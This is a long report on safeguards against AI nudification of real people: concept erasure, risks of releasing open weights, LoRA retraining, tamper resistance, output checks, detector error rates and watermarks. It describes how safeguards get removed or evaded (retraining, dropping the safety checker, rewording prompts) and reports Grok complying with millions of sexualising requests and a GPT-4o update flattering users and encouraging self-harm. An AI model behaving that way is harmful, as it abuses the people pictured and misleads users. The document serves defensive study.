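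In extreme cases, training a model not to produce nudity stops it from working properly. *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025) excludes two methods from its robustness comparison because attacks on them succeeded only 4.2% and 5.3% of the time. It attributes these low rates to the erasure having ruined the models, so that they produced little of anything an attacker might want.

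The usual quality scores can miss damage to a model's ability to draw anatomy. Researchers often calculate them from captions of everyday scenes, and Gandikota and colleagues point out that the collection they used contains no nudity. A model could lose all ability to produce life drawings and medical illustrations and still score well. *SafeDiffusion-R1* reports that its strictest version may harm related content, and *Obliviate* that stronger erasure badly reduced one model's image quality. Data filtering has similar side effects. In the study that filtered out children, one model became worse at drawing playgrounds, presumably because most playground pictures had children in them and were removed.

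Developers should publish results for swimwear, breastfeeding, medical pictures and classical art next to their nudity counts. They should also count breasts and genitals separately from armpits and feet, so that a model doesn't get a better safety score for refusing harmless requests such as beach scenes.

### Sexualised pictures with clothes on

Removing nudity from the training data doesn't stop a model from producing sexualised pictures of clothed people. Many of the requests that Grok fulfilled were for revealing outfits or sheer fabric, which a model can learn from fashion photos and swimwear adverts that no nudity filter would remove. It can then add a bikini to an uploaded photo of a colleague. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue includes semi-nude pictures in its definition of synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery, and warns that people can misuse clothes-changing tools made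 for the fashion industry.

A developer could filter more widely and also remove pictures of underwear, swimwear and tight clothing. This would make the model much less useful to clothes shops, and the model could still produce a picture of someone in a business suit in a sexual pose. The most drastic option is to remove all pictures of people. Developers of an earlier image model did this, and afterwards they couldn't get it to show people at all. That would defeat the purpose of a photo editor. Whether a swimsuit picture is abusive depends on whose body it shows and who asked for it, so checks on the request and the result are better suited to these cases.

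### The case for and against acting in the weights

The main argument for changing the model is that every copy includes the change, whereas people who download a model can easily remove its filters. For this reason, *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) describes concept erasure as the main technique for making open-weight models safer. Cui and colleagues traced most of the material on 4chan to models that had no effective safeguards of this kind. A safeguard in the weights also doesn't require anyone to inspect users' private photos, and it makes abuse harder for people who don't know how to modify a model.

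The main argument against training a model not to produce nudity is that the restriction applies whether or not the person pictured agreed to the edit. The operator of a hosted service can make an exception for someone who proves they are the person pictured, but only if the model can still do the edit. The developer also has to decide whether to train in the restriction before releasing the model, and someone who downloads the model can retrain it to produce nudity.

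For open-weight editors meant for general use, the benefits of training the model not to produce nudity seem to outweigh the drawbacks. Most people who recolour coats or restore family photos never need the model to draw a nude body, and artists and doctors who do could use a hosted service that checks consent. A hosted service has less need to remove nudity from the model because it can rely on other checks.

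The consent objection doesn't apply to sexual images of children. But developers can't generate such images to check whether their training worked. *Evaluation without Generation* notes that this is illegal too. They have to rely on stand-ins, such as the child wearing glasses, or on methods that examine the model's weights without generating an image.

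## What happens to safeguards when the model can be downloaded

The developer of an open-weight model can choose its safeguards only before publishing the weights. After that, each person with a copy decides which ones to keep.

### Why control passes to the user

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.0 in August 2022 with a licence and a classifier that blocked sexual pictures. The classifier was separate from the model, so users could leave it out, as Kamachee, Casper and colleagues explain in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025).

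A safeguard in the weights is harder to remove because the user has to fine-tune the model, which means retraining it on new examples to adjust the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards. A developer can at best hope to make the retraining too much trouble.

Developers can't recall old copies either. In April 2025 OpenAI went back to an earlier version of its hosted model GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model with over 3 million downloads a month, because the copies are on other people's computers.

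### What a LoRA changes

Retraining a whole image model takes a lot of memory, because the software may have to adjust billions of numbers. A LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation) leaves those numbers alone and learns a small correction to them. If $W$ is one of the model's grids of weights, the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is a tall, narrow grid and $A$ is a short, wide one. Suppose $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, so it holds a million numbers. If $B$ has 10 columns and $A$ has 10 rows, they hold 20,000 numbers between them, and the software trains only those. The result is a small file that people can share and attach to other copies of the same model.

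A few pictures are enough because the model has already learned how faces, bodies and light look in photographs, so the LoRA only has to learn what is particular to one person or style. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found creators who had used as few as 20 pictures of someone, and a tutorial that advertised training in 15 minutes.

If an image editor can't draw a convincing nude body, a LoRA can add that ability too.

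### Nearly 35,000 models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues collected the records of every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where people share image models. They found 34,439, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Four fifths were LoRAs. The models came from 2,804 accounts, and 975 came from a single account. Some of the people depicted weren't famous in any ordinary sense, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

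The researchers then labelled 15,349 Stable Diffusion and FLUX models by hand, using their names and descriptions. This sample left out models with few downloads and also covered Hugging Face, a larger site for all kinds of AI models. About 2,080 models were meant to depict a real person, and 96% of those depicted women. None of the descriptions mentioned the person's consent.

The larger count covers models that can depict a real person, and many of their users may never have made a sexual picture with them. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of these models "sexy" and under 1% "nude" or "nsfw". But Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to hide a model's purpose. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't run any of the models. A single download can also lead to no pictures or to thousands.

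### How much abuse depends on open models

In the 4chan study, Cui and colleagues followed links posted on the board and found 4,216 downloadable models, 1,451 of which their publishers described as sexual. Of the sexual models, 864 were LoRAs of a particular person, nearly always a female celebrity. The other 587 were for a kind of scene or a type of person. These are probably the bigger threat to private individuals because they work with anyone's photo.

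Much less is known about the models behind nudification websites. Ding and colleagues note that site operators say they use generative AI but don't name the model. The researchers also knew of no study that had traced sites to models. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue reports that most of the sites run open-weight models, which is plausible, but nobody has published a measured share.

Kamachee and colleagues counted what people had shared on Civitai for each of three generations of Stable Diffusion. The counts offer some evidence of how much a developer's choices matter.

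| Version | Sexual images in the training data | Add-ons and variants tagged as sexual | Sexual variants for each non-sexual one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x (2022) | Largely unfiltered | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| 2.x (2022) | Filtered | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL (2023) | Not reported | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The last column suggests that filtering had a smaller effect than the fall from 37,075 to 186 implies. At a ratio of 0.20, version 2 had only about 930 non-sexual variants, compared with roughly 76,000 for version 1. Few people built anything on version 2, so most of the fall reflects its general unpopularity. The filtering may have caused some of that unpopularity, since users complained that the model was poor at nudity, and also at celebrities and artists' styles.

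Anyone could have retrained Stable Diffusion 2 to draw nude bodies, but few people seem to have done so while version 1 was still available. Filtering the training data therefore kept abusers from using version 2, but they could still do the same things with version 1. Developers also learned that filtering could hurt a model commercially, and Kamachee and colleagues believe that Stability AI went back to training on sexual images for SDXL.

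### Training a model to resist retraining

Some researchers have tried to make the retraining itself fail. This is called tamper resistance, or model immunization. Before release, software simulates someone retraining the model on unwanted pictures, measures how well that worked, and adjusts the weights so that the next attempt works less well. In simplified form, it looks for the weights $\theta$ that make this score as high as possible:

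$$L_{\text{harm}}(R(\theta)) - \lambda\,L_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta)$$

$R(\theta)$ is the model after the simulated retraining, and $L_{\text{harm}}$ is its error on the unwanted pictures. $L_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the released model's error on everything else, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to that error. A model with a high score can still draw coats and streets, but someone who tries to retrain it to draw nudity gets poor results.

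*GIFT* (2025) presents a method that, according to Kamachee and colleagues, withstood up to 2,500 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) of retraining on sexual images while still letting the model learn harmless ones. But developers of these defences tend to report better results than outsiders do. Casper and colleagues find that when other teams test the defences, the best withstand only several hundred steps. Much of that evidence comes from language models, so the figure for image models could differ. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

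*Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests one likely reason for the gap, which is that the defence trains against a simulated abuser and a real one may act slightly differently. The researchers tested four immunization methods, changing one part of the attack at a time, such as the training examples or the training procedure. These changes took little effort but greatly weakened the protection. In many cases the immunized model relearned the unwanted ability nearly as well as an unprotected one. The image-generation tests used artists' styles instead of nudity, but a defence that depends on guessing the abuser's procedure would presumably have the same weakness with either.

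People who adapt a model for ordinary purposes can accidentally undo concept erasure. *Erased but Recoverable* traces part of the problem to attention heads, the small units that relate parts of a picture and its prompt to each other. Some heads barely change during ordinary retraining. If erasure has altered them, later retraining tends to pull their output back towards the original model's. The paper's method leaves those heads unchanged and erases the concept elsewhere in the network. The paper reports that less of the erased content returned with this method.

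Protective noise has a similar problem. One proposal is for developers to train their models to respond to the noise, so that any edit of a protected photo fails. Kang, Park and Ahn (2026), in *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, tested how long that training lasts when someone tries to remove it. They scored protection by how much the edit of a protected photo differed from the edit of an unprotected copy. A model without that training scored 0.225.

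| Version of the model | Score at release | Score after 20 rounds of removal | Fidelity when reproducing unprotected pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to respond to the noise | 0.751 | 0.118 | 30.9 dB |
| Also trained against long removal attempts | 0.743 | 0.622 | 25.7 dB |

The first version lost its protection after one round. The second kept most of its protection for all 20 rounds but reproduced ordinary pictures less faithfully, which would affect everyone who used the model. A repeat of the experiment ended with a score of 0.495 instead of 0.622. Kang and colleagues call their result "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security". Their tests used paintings, and the score can't distinguish a blocked edit from one that just looks bad.

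None of these results covers a current image editor. Li and colleagues generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Kang and colleagues used version 2.1. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) did test resistance to relearning sexual content, but also on version 1.4. *TEA* (2026) erases nudity from the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 but treats retraining as out of scope. Black Forest Labs' encouraging figures for FLUX.2 describe the models as released, before anyone modifies them.

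Developers rarely publish such tests themselves. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports for ten popular open-weight video models, and none mentioned checking what the model would produce after retraining. A developer that advertises a safeguard in the weights should say roughly how many pictures and how much computing someone would need to remove it. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether the safeguard would stop a teenager or only delay him by a few hours.

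### Sites that host the models

Most people get these models from a few sharing sites, which can refuse to host a file but can't delete the copies people already have. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face, one of the two main sites, banned content that depicted people without their consent, yet Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 models of real people there. Civitai, the other main site, banned suggestive pictures of real people but didn't clearly ban models that could make them, so an uploader could stay within the rules by advertising a model with a picture of the person clothed.

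Pressure from payment firms helped to change this. Civitai lost its card processor in May 2025 (404 Media, *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). That month it also banned models of real people, citing both payment firms and new laws (404 Media, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). Tensor.Art, a similar site, restricted both models of celebrities and pornography in general, which affected people making lawful pictures of invented adults. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* calls the payment firms the "ultimate arbiter" of pornographic content.

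Users soon reuploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Kamachee and colleagues add that some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. By early 2026, 98.7% of the sexual models that Cui and colleagues found through 4chan were on a single archive site. The original hosts had deleted 63% of the archived models at least once.

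Still, 5,000 is about a seventh of the number that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. The archive may hold many of the others, but a casual user now has to know where to look. The ban probably reduced abuse by people who wouldn't go searching, though nobody seems to have measured the change in downloads.

Screening uploads works better than deleting models later, because thousands of copies of a deleted model may already exist. Civitai has reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site designed for photorealistic pictures of minors. Closing the busiest accounts would also help, because a single uploader can produce many models.

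A ban on likenesses does little to protect a private person, because an abuser needs only a photo. Hosts should also refuse models whose names, descriptions or sample pictures advertise undressing people. General models for adult content are a harder case, because people can use the same file to draw an invented adult or to undress a neighbour. Civitai still hosted sexual models in May 2026. That month, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for terms associated with abuse and got more than 29,000 results. One of the terms was "realistic", so many of those models may be harmless.

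### Whether to release the weights

There are good reasons to release a model's weights. Most research on concept erasure and protective noise needed models that outsiders could open and alter. People who run an editor at home can restore family photos or retouch medical pictures without sending them to a company, and small firms can build products without depending on a few large suppliers. Kamachee and colleagues criticise several developers harshly but don't conclude that open-weight models do more harm than good.

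The main argument against releasing a model for download is that any mistake becomes permanent. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM.

Kamachee and colleagues reject the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument for release, which holds that one more model makes little difference because abusers already have what they need. They argue that many abusers are teenagers with little technical skill, whom a small obstacle may put off. They point to online piracy, where removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. That comparison supports making existing tools harder to find, but it gives less support to adding safeguards to a new model, because the old models remain just as easy to get.

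How much a release helps abusers therefore depends on the model. Stable Diffusion 2 gave them almost nothing, because version 1 suited them better, but FLUX seems to have given them more. Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month FLUX came out, and by December 44.3% of the FLUX LoRAs in Hawkins and colleagues' sample depicted real people. An editor that could undress someone convincingly from one photo and one sentence would probably help abusers more than another text-to-image model that needs 20 pictures of the victim.

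Developers could measure this before release. They could run the new editor and the best downloadable one on the same synthetic photos of clothed adults, before and after modest retraining, and compare how often each produces a convincing nude image in which the person is still recognisable.

A developer also has choices between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

| Option | What the developer can still control | What users get | Main weakness |
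|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Only its future versions | Freedom to inspect, alter and run the model in private | Nobody can undo a mistake |
| Release under a restrictive licence | Businesses it can identify and sue | The same, within the licence's terms | Anonymous users can ignore the terms |
| Staged release | Everything until the last stage | Limited access first, the weights later | Control still ends with the last stage |
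| Hosted access only | Every request, account and version | Use of the model, with little chance to study it | The operator may not use its control |

Licences have a poor record of stopping individuals from misusing models. Stable Video Diffusion's licence prohibits NCII in two sections, yet Kamachee and colleagues found that it was one of four video models used disproportionately for sexual content. Results for hosted models are mixed. Kamachee and colleagues know of no large-scale use of OpenAI's DALL-E 2, a hosted generator from 2022, to make NCII of particular people, but Grok, which is also hosted, produced millions of sexualised images.

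Staged release can begin with a small group of testers, or with a hosted copy that customers can retrain while the developer monitors what they try to do. In another version, the developer keeps part of the model on its own server and gives users the rest. Casper and colleagues point out that this is slow for image generators, because the two parts have to communicate at every drawing step, and that a determined user may be able to reconstruct the missing part.

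*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that developers who choose openness should accept safeguards as part of it, but concedes that built-in safeguards are at an early stage. For editors that work on photos of people, that is a good reason to release in stages. The developer should first host the editor and pay outsiders to try retraining it to undress people. It should publish the weights only if the retrained copy is no better at this than the models anyone can already download. University groups and small companies may not be able to afford months of hosting, but they could send the model to a shared testing centre instead if someone funded one.

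## Checks on the finished image

A company that hosts its editor can inspect every finished picture and withhold the ones that break its rules. Abusers can often get past a prompt filter by rewording their request, but a nude picture of a colleague looks the same whatever the wording. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, the check on pictures caught more violations than the check on prompts.

The operator still pays to generate the images it blocks after checking them. It also can't check images that people make with a downloaded model.

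### What the software looks for

The checker that came with Stable Diffusion in 2022 compared each picture with a list of banned concepts. Its developers didn't document it, so *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) worked out the method from the code. The software turns the picture into a list of numbers, $e$, that represents its content. It then measures how similar $e$ is to each of 17 stored lists, $c_1$ to $c_{17}$, which come from short text descriptions. It discards the picture if any similarity exceeds the limit for that concept, $\tau_k$:

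$$\frac{e \cdot c_k}{\|e\|\,\|c_k\|} > \tau_k \quad \text{for any } k$$

If the picture also resembles one of a few "special care" concepts, the checker lowers all 17 limits.

Unlike a similarity score, a body-part detector shows which part of the picture caused the problem. NudeNet, a free detector that many researchers use, returns a list of body parts, each with a label such as "belly exposed" or "belly covered", a score from 0 to 1 and a box marking its position.

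Both tools have fixed categories, so an operator with a different rule has to adapt the software. A vision-language model can instead take the rule as text, along with the picture. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical policy that allows nudity in medical or educational pictures and a family policy that blocks all nudity. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), people labeled one set of images under five policies, and the share that broke the rules ranged from none to 59%, depending on the policy.

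### Comparing the photo before and after

The operator of an image editor can compare the finished image with the uploaded photo to check whether the same person appears in both and whether the edit exposed more of their body. The operator of a text-to-image generator has only the finished image to check.

One way to measure exposure is to divide the visible person into body skin, face, clothes and hair. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) defines a skin score from the area $A$ of each:

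$$\text{skin} = \frac{A_{\text{body}}}{A_{\text{body}} + A_{\text{face}} + A_{\text{clothes}} + A_{\text{hair}}}$$

The top line leaves out the face so that ordinary portraits don't get high scores.

Suppose a user asks an editor to remove someone's jacket and show the short-sleeved shirt underneath. In the original image, hands and neck make up 5% of the visible person, the face 10%, clothes 75% and hair 10%, so the score is 0.05. Revealing the forearms raises body skin to 15% and the score to 0.15. The table compares this edit with two others, using invented numbers.

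| Edit | Skin score before | Skin score after | Intimate parts newly exposed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach photo made brighter | 0.60 | 0.61 | None | Allow |
| Jacket removed to show a shirt | 0.05 | 0.15 | None | Allow |
| Clothed person made nude | 0.05 | 0.80 | Yes | Block |

A check on the result alone could easily block the beach photo, because people in swimwear show a lot of skin. A check that compares the result with the original allows it, because almost nothing changed.

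The skin score isn't enough by itself because it can rise when the person's clothes haven't changed. Suppose the face and hair make up 20% of the person in the beach photo. Cropping out the head would raise the score from 0.60 to 0.75, a bigger rise than removing the jacket caused. Body-part labels are a better basis for the decision. The operator should block an edit if the result exposes an intimate part that the upload didn't, even if the upload was only a headshot.

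Face matching has limited use because an abuser can restore a distorted face, so a failed match shouldn't be a reason to allow a nude result. It is more useful when a user uploads several pictures. In 28.4% of the Grok cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, the user wanted a particular costume and typically supplied a second picture showing it. Someone could also upload photos of a clothed friend and a nude stranger. The result might be no more revealing than the stranger's photo, so the software has to identify the friend in the result and compare her with her own photo.

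The comparison also allows someone to brighten a stolen nude photo, since the edit exposes nothing new. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) similarly distinguishes brightening an intimate picture from editing it to expose more.

It isn't clear that any deployed editor makes this comparison. OpenAI doesn't mention comparing the two pictures in its account of its checks, although the same monitoring model handles both and could presumably compare them. Other companies may make the comparison without saying so.

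Researchers compare the edited image with the original when they grade results. Lee and colleagues gave their grading models the original photo so that the models could identify what the edit had added. Fontana and colleagues used a vision-language model to make the same comparison in the Grok conversations. On their test set of 200 conversations, the model found more than 98% of the requests for sexualised pictures and more than 98% of the cases in which Grok complied.

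That test probably overstates the model's performance. Conversations that the model hadn't flagged made up half of the test set but about 95% of the full collection. The percentages are consistent with one missed case among the 100 unflagged conversations in the test. If 1% of all 47,398 unflagged conversations were missed cases, the model overlooked about 470 and found only about three quarters of the total. One missed case is far too few to give a reliable rate, but the calculation shows why an operator should check a large sample of the pictures its filter allows.

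The human annotator rejected flags in about 2% of all conversations with images. Some of those images may still have been sexualised, because the annotator upheld a flag only if there was also an explicit request.

### How often detectors are wrong

Piao and colleagues compare detectors on the sexual images in UnsafeBench, a public test set. They use the F1 score, which combines the share of bad images a detector catches with the share of its flags that are right. Out of 100, NudeNet scored 62.4, Google's ShieldGemma 2 scored 72.9 and the old Stable Diffusion checker scored 78.5. Piao and colleagues' own model, SafeGuard-VL, scored 89.0. NudeNet was at a disadvantage because some of the sexual images contain no nudity.

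The Stable Diffusion checker did much worse in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), agreeing with human labels on only 59.0% of 400 generated images. OpenAI's free classifier for developers agreed on 89.2%. The labels were for unsafe images in general, which may explain the Stable Diffusion checker's poor result.

Detectors miss obvious nudity too. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) checked a body-part detector by hand on pictures chosen for their easily visible nudity. The detector found at least one exposed part in only 68% to 73% of them.

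A high detection rate can also be misleading. *ReVision* (2026) tested three vision-language models on pictures from prompts that asked for nudity. Qwen2.5-VL-7B flagged 98.2% of them, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-4o flagged 59.3% and 74.1%, not necessarily in that order. But many of the pictures meant to show nude men showed them clothed or only partly undressed. The test counted it as an error when a model correctly left such a picture unflagged, so the model with the highest score may flag too much. GPT-4o also declined to answer for 41 of the test's 800 pictures, 40 of which included public figures. An operator has to decide in advance whether to block a picture when the checker gives no answer.

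Song and colleagues tested whether models follow a written policy or just react to risky-looking pictures. They paired 265 images with different policies to make 2,000 cases, covering nudity and six other subjects. The "both policies" column shows how often a model judged an image correctly under both a policy that allowed it and one that blocked it.

| Checker | Accuracy | Right under both policies | Time per image |
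|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 1.6% | 0.28 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5% | 1.04 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2% | 50.6% | 5.96 s |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 72.1% | 0.16 s |
| People | 89.0% | Not given | Not given |

Llama Guard 4, a model built for safety checks, did little better than chance. Song and colleagues trained their own model, PolicyShiftGuard, on policies like those in half of the test. On the other half, which used new policies, its accuracy was 69.9%, compared with 78.3% for Gemini. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, and nudity was one of the easier subjects for many models. A current model with a clear rule about undressing people might therefore do considerably better than these averages.

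### Choosing the threshold

The best threshold depends on how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Suppose letting an abusive picture through does $k$ times as much harm as blocking a lawful one, and the probability that a picture is abusive is $p$. Blocking it does less harm on average when

$$p > \frac{1}{1+k}$$

If $k$ is 99, the operator should block any picture with more than a 1% chance of being abusive. But detector scores aren't probabilities of abuse, so the operator has to use labelled examples to measure how often pictures with each score are abusive.

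Researchers have used very different thresholds for NudeNet. *VisualErase* (2026) reports results at 0.45, *SHIFT* used 0.6, and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) used 0.8 because lower settings produced too many false positives. In the example in NudeNet's documentation, an exposed belly scores 0.799, which would count as a detection at 0.6 but not at 0.8.

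At a threshold of 0.45, NudeNet flagged 19.5% of the pictures in one of *VisualErase*'s tests and 30.5% in another, though a stricter rule found no recognisable explicit anatomy in either set. In the researchers' check of the stricter rule on 83 pictures, it wrongly flagged none of the 64 harmless ones but missed four of the 19 that showed such anatomy. The stricter rule suits a study meant to count only clear cases, but a live filter that missed about a fifth of nude pictures would be a poor safeguard. Because the check included only 64 harmless pictures, the rule's actual false positive rate could be as high as about 5%.

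Detectors disagree about the same images. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), the share of one image set rated unsafe ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% across four detectors. The detectors agreed on which sets were worse, so they are more reliable for comparing sets of images than for judging a single image.

Comparing a detector's scores for the photo before and after the edit should let the operator use a lower threshold without blocking as many lawful edits. If the detector mistakes a beige shirt for bare skin, it will probably make the same mistake in both pictures, so the difference between the scores will stay small.

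### Errors by sex, skin tone and art style

*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three classifiers on artistic nudes. Two of them wrongly flagged female figures significantly more often than male ones, and results varied between artistic periods.

Part of the difference in how these checks treat men and women comes from the rules themselves. The NudeNet detector has separate labels for exposed male and female breasts, and operators commonly treat only the female label as nudity. The rule therefore depends on the software correctly classifying a person's sex from the picture, and an error can block an image of a shirtless man or allow one of a topless woman.

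Counting how many pictures of each sex a detector flags doesn't prove that it is biased. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) ran a detector on generated pictures partly because the women in them so often showed bare skin. A higher rate for women could come from the detector or from an image model that draws them in fewer clothes. To tell which, people have to label the pictures first.

Error rates by skin tone are harder to find. Early detectors counted skin-coloured pixels, so lighting and skin colour affected their results. Modern detectors learn from examples, but they can still do worse on people who are rare in those examples. OpenAI's CSAM classifier missed a far larger share of the images tagged as showing Black children than of the other images, which is a good reason to test nudity detectors for the same problem. Before-and-after comparisons need this test too, because software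 that mistakes dark skin for clothing will underestimate how much an edit exposed.

### Sexualised pictures without nudity

A nudity detector can work perfectly and still allow a picture of a colleague in a bikini or a sexual pose. Some commercial tools have finer categories. Sightengine's *Nudity Detection* lists separate labels for bikinis, one-piece swimsuits and miniskirts, and for settings such as a pool or the sea. An operator could use these to allow swimwear at a pool and block it in an office, but an abuser can get around that rule by asking for a pool setting.

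The original photo is a more useful guide than the setting to whether an edit has exposed someone. If a woman is wearing a suit in the upload and a bikini in the result, the edit has clearly exposed her, whatever the setting.

Many sexualising edits change something other than how much skin is visible. Fontana and colleagues found that a quarter of the confirmed Grok conversations involved added effects or props, such as making someone look wet or adding another person in an intimate pose. Another 10.3% involved enlarging or reshaping body parts. A vision-language model could apply a written rule against such edits, but even the researchers didn't always agree on what counted as intimate.

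Operators could reduce that problem by checking whether clothes have become shorter, thinner or more open, which is easier to judge than whether a picture is sexual. This check would also stop a shopper from trying on a swimsuit in her own photo, so it needs to come with a way for her to prove who she is.

### Delay and computing cost

Checking every image need not slow an editor much. *SafeVision* (2025) timed a small nudity classifier at 0.096 seconds per image, its own model at 0.313 seconds and larger models such as GPT-4o at around five seconds. Edits in Yang and colleagues' tests averaged 6.1 seconds on Gemini and 17.6 seconds on GPT Image. The small classifier would add less than 2% to the wait, while a five-second check would add between 28% and 82%.

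Song and colleagues report that PolicyShiftGuard takes 0.16 seconds per image. At that speed, checking the 4 billion images that OpenAI's users make each week would take about 1,100 copies running continuously. Comparing each result with the original might double that. A company that generates that many images can probably afford the checks.

An operator can also run a fast classifier on every picture and send only the doubtful ones to a slower model. If the fast classifier takes 0.1 seconds and sends a tenth of pictures to a model that takes five seconds, the average delay is 0.6 seconds. The fast classifier needs a low threshold for flagging pictures, because any picture it doesn't flag goes straight to the user. Any edit that leaves a real person in noticeably less clothing should go to the slower model, even if the fast classifier finds no nudity.

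## Watermarks, forensic detection and matching of known images

Someone who finds a nudified picture online usually has only the file, without the original photo or the request behind it. They may want to know whether AI made the picture, which tool made it, or whether anyone has already reported it. Each question needs different technology. Forensic detectors estimate whether AI was involved, watermarks and signed metadata can identify the tool, and fingerprints can match the picture to one already reported.

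None of these methods can establish whether the person pictured consented. A perfect AI detector would flag a nude portrait that a woman had retouched with AI herself, but not a real photo that her ex-partner posted without asking her.

### Signed records attached to the file

Content Credentials are a record of a file's origin, stored in the file itself. They follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The company whose tool made the image writes the record and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has since altered the picture or the record.

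The record can include the company, the model and the time of generation to the second, as a sample result in OpenAI's developer guide *Content provenance* shows. Camera makers and news organisations use the same standard for real photographs, so a valid record doesn't by itself mean that AI was involved.

These records are easy to lose. A screenshot copies the picture but not the record, and OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says that uploading a picture, resizing it or changing its file format can also remove or break the record. Most pictures that reach a victim have probably been through at least one of these.

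### Watermarks in the pixels

To leave a signal that survives a screenshot, OpenAI also adds SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe how it works. An encoder, $f$, makes slight changes to a finished picture $x$. A decoder, $g$, then examines a picture and answers +1 if it finds the mark and −1 if it doesn't. The developers train the two networks together, and apply a random everyday change $\tau$, such as compression or a small rotation, before the decoder gives its answer:

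$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))), +1) + \ell(g(\tau(x)), -1)\big] \quad \text{with } d(x, f(x)) \le \epsilon$$

Here $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalises the decoder for missing a mark, and the second for finding one in an unmarked picture. $\epsilon$ limits how different the marked copy may look, much like the limit on protective noise. Raising $\epsilon$ makes the mark easier to detect but also easier to see.

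*Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the version of SynthID that Google offers to partners found 99.72% of watermarks after the harshest changes in Google's own test, compared with 83.37% for the next best method. Both wrongly found a watermark in 0.1% of unmarked pictures. That is a small risk for someone checking one picture, but a social network that scanned a million unmarked pictures would get about 1,000 false alarms.

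The test covered everyday damage. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has really solved deliberate removal or forgery of marks, so they aim to make both difficult and expensive. A forged mark could make a real intimate photo look AI-generated.

In October 2026 Google opened its SynthID checker to anyone who signs in. It recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that Apple will follow. xAI isn't on the list, so the checker would find no mark in a picture from Grok. To use the checker, a victim must also upload the intimate picture to Google. Rijo reports that the company deletes the upload after the check but keeps a short record derived from it for 24 hours. Those terms are reasonable, but many victims will still not want to upload the picture.

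### Tracing an account and supporting a complaint

A victim can't learn from a watermark who made the picture. OpenAI, for example, leaves details of the user and the prompt out of its provenance signals. But if a record survives that shows which model made the picture and exactly when, and the company still has its logs from that day, the police could ask for them, which would narrow the search a lot.

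A watermark can also hold a payload, a string of bits hidden in the picture along with the mark. Gowal and colleagues say payloads can distinguish between models or users. A 32-bit payload, for example, has about 4.3 billion possible values, enough to give every account on a large service its own code. The company could then trace a picture to an account even after several people had taken screenshots of it. However, longer payloads are harder to keep both invisible and durable.

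The same code would let a company identify whoever made an anonymous political cartoon. A sensible compromise would be to add account codes only to edits of photos of real people, and to look up a code only when a court orders it.

Marks are less useful as proof that a nude picture is fake. OpenAI warns that its signals don't show how much of a picture its tools generated or edited. If someone managed to brighten a stolen nude photo with an OpenAI tool, the result would carry the same kind of mark as a picture with an AI-generated body. A headteacher who finds a mark on a picture of a colleague learns that an AI tool processed it, but not whether the body is real.

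The larger problem is that the companies that watermark their pictures are mostly the ones that already try to refuse nudification. Nudification websites seem mostly to run open-weight models. SynthID is added after the picture is finished, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can skip a step like that, as users did with Stable Diffusion's original safety checker. Some other watermarks are built into the generation process and take more work to remove, but a user who has the weights can retrain or replace the part that adds them. Older models that never added a watermark are also still available. The absence of a watermark is therefore almost no evidence that a picture is real.

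Marks could still expose a nudification app that secretly sends photos to a mainstream company's model. OpenAI marks pictures made through its API, except those from a few models it plans to retire soon. A marked picture from such an app would give OpenAI a reason to look for the developer's account and close it.

### Detectors that work without a mark

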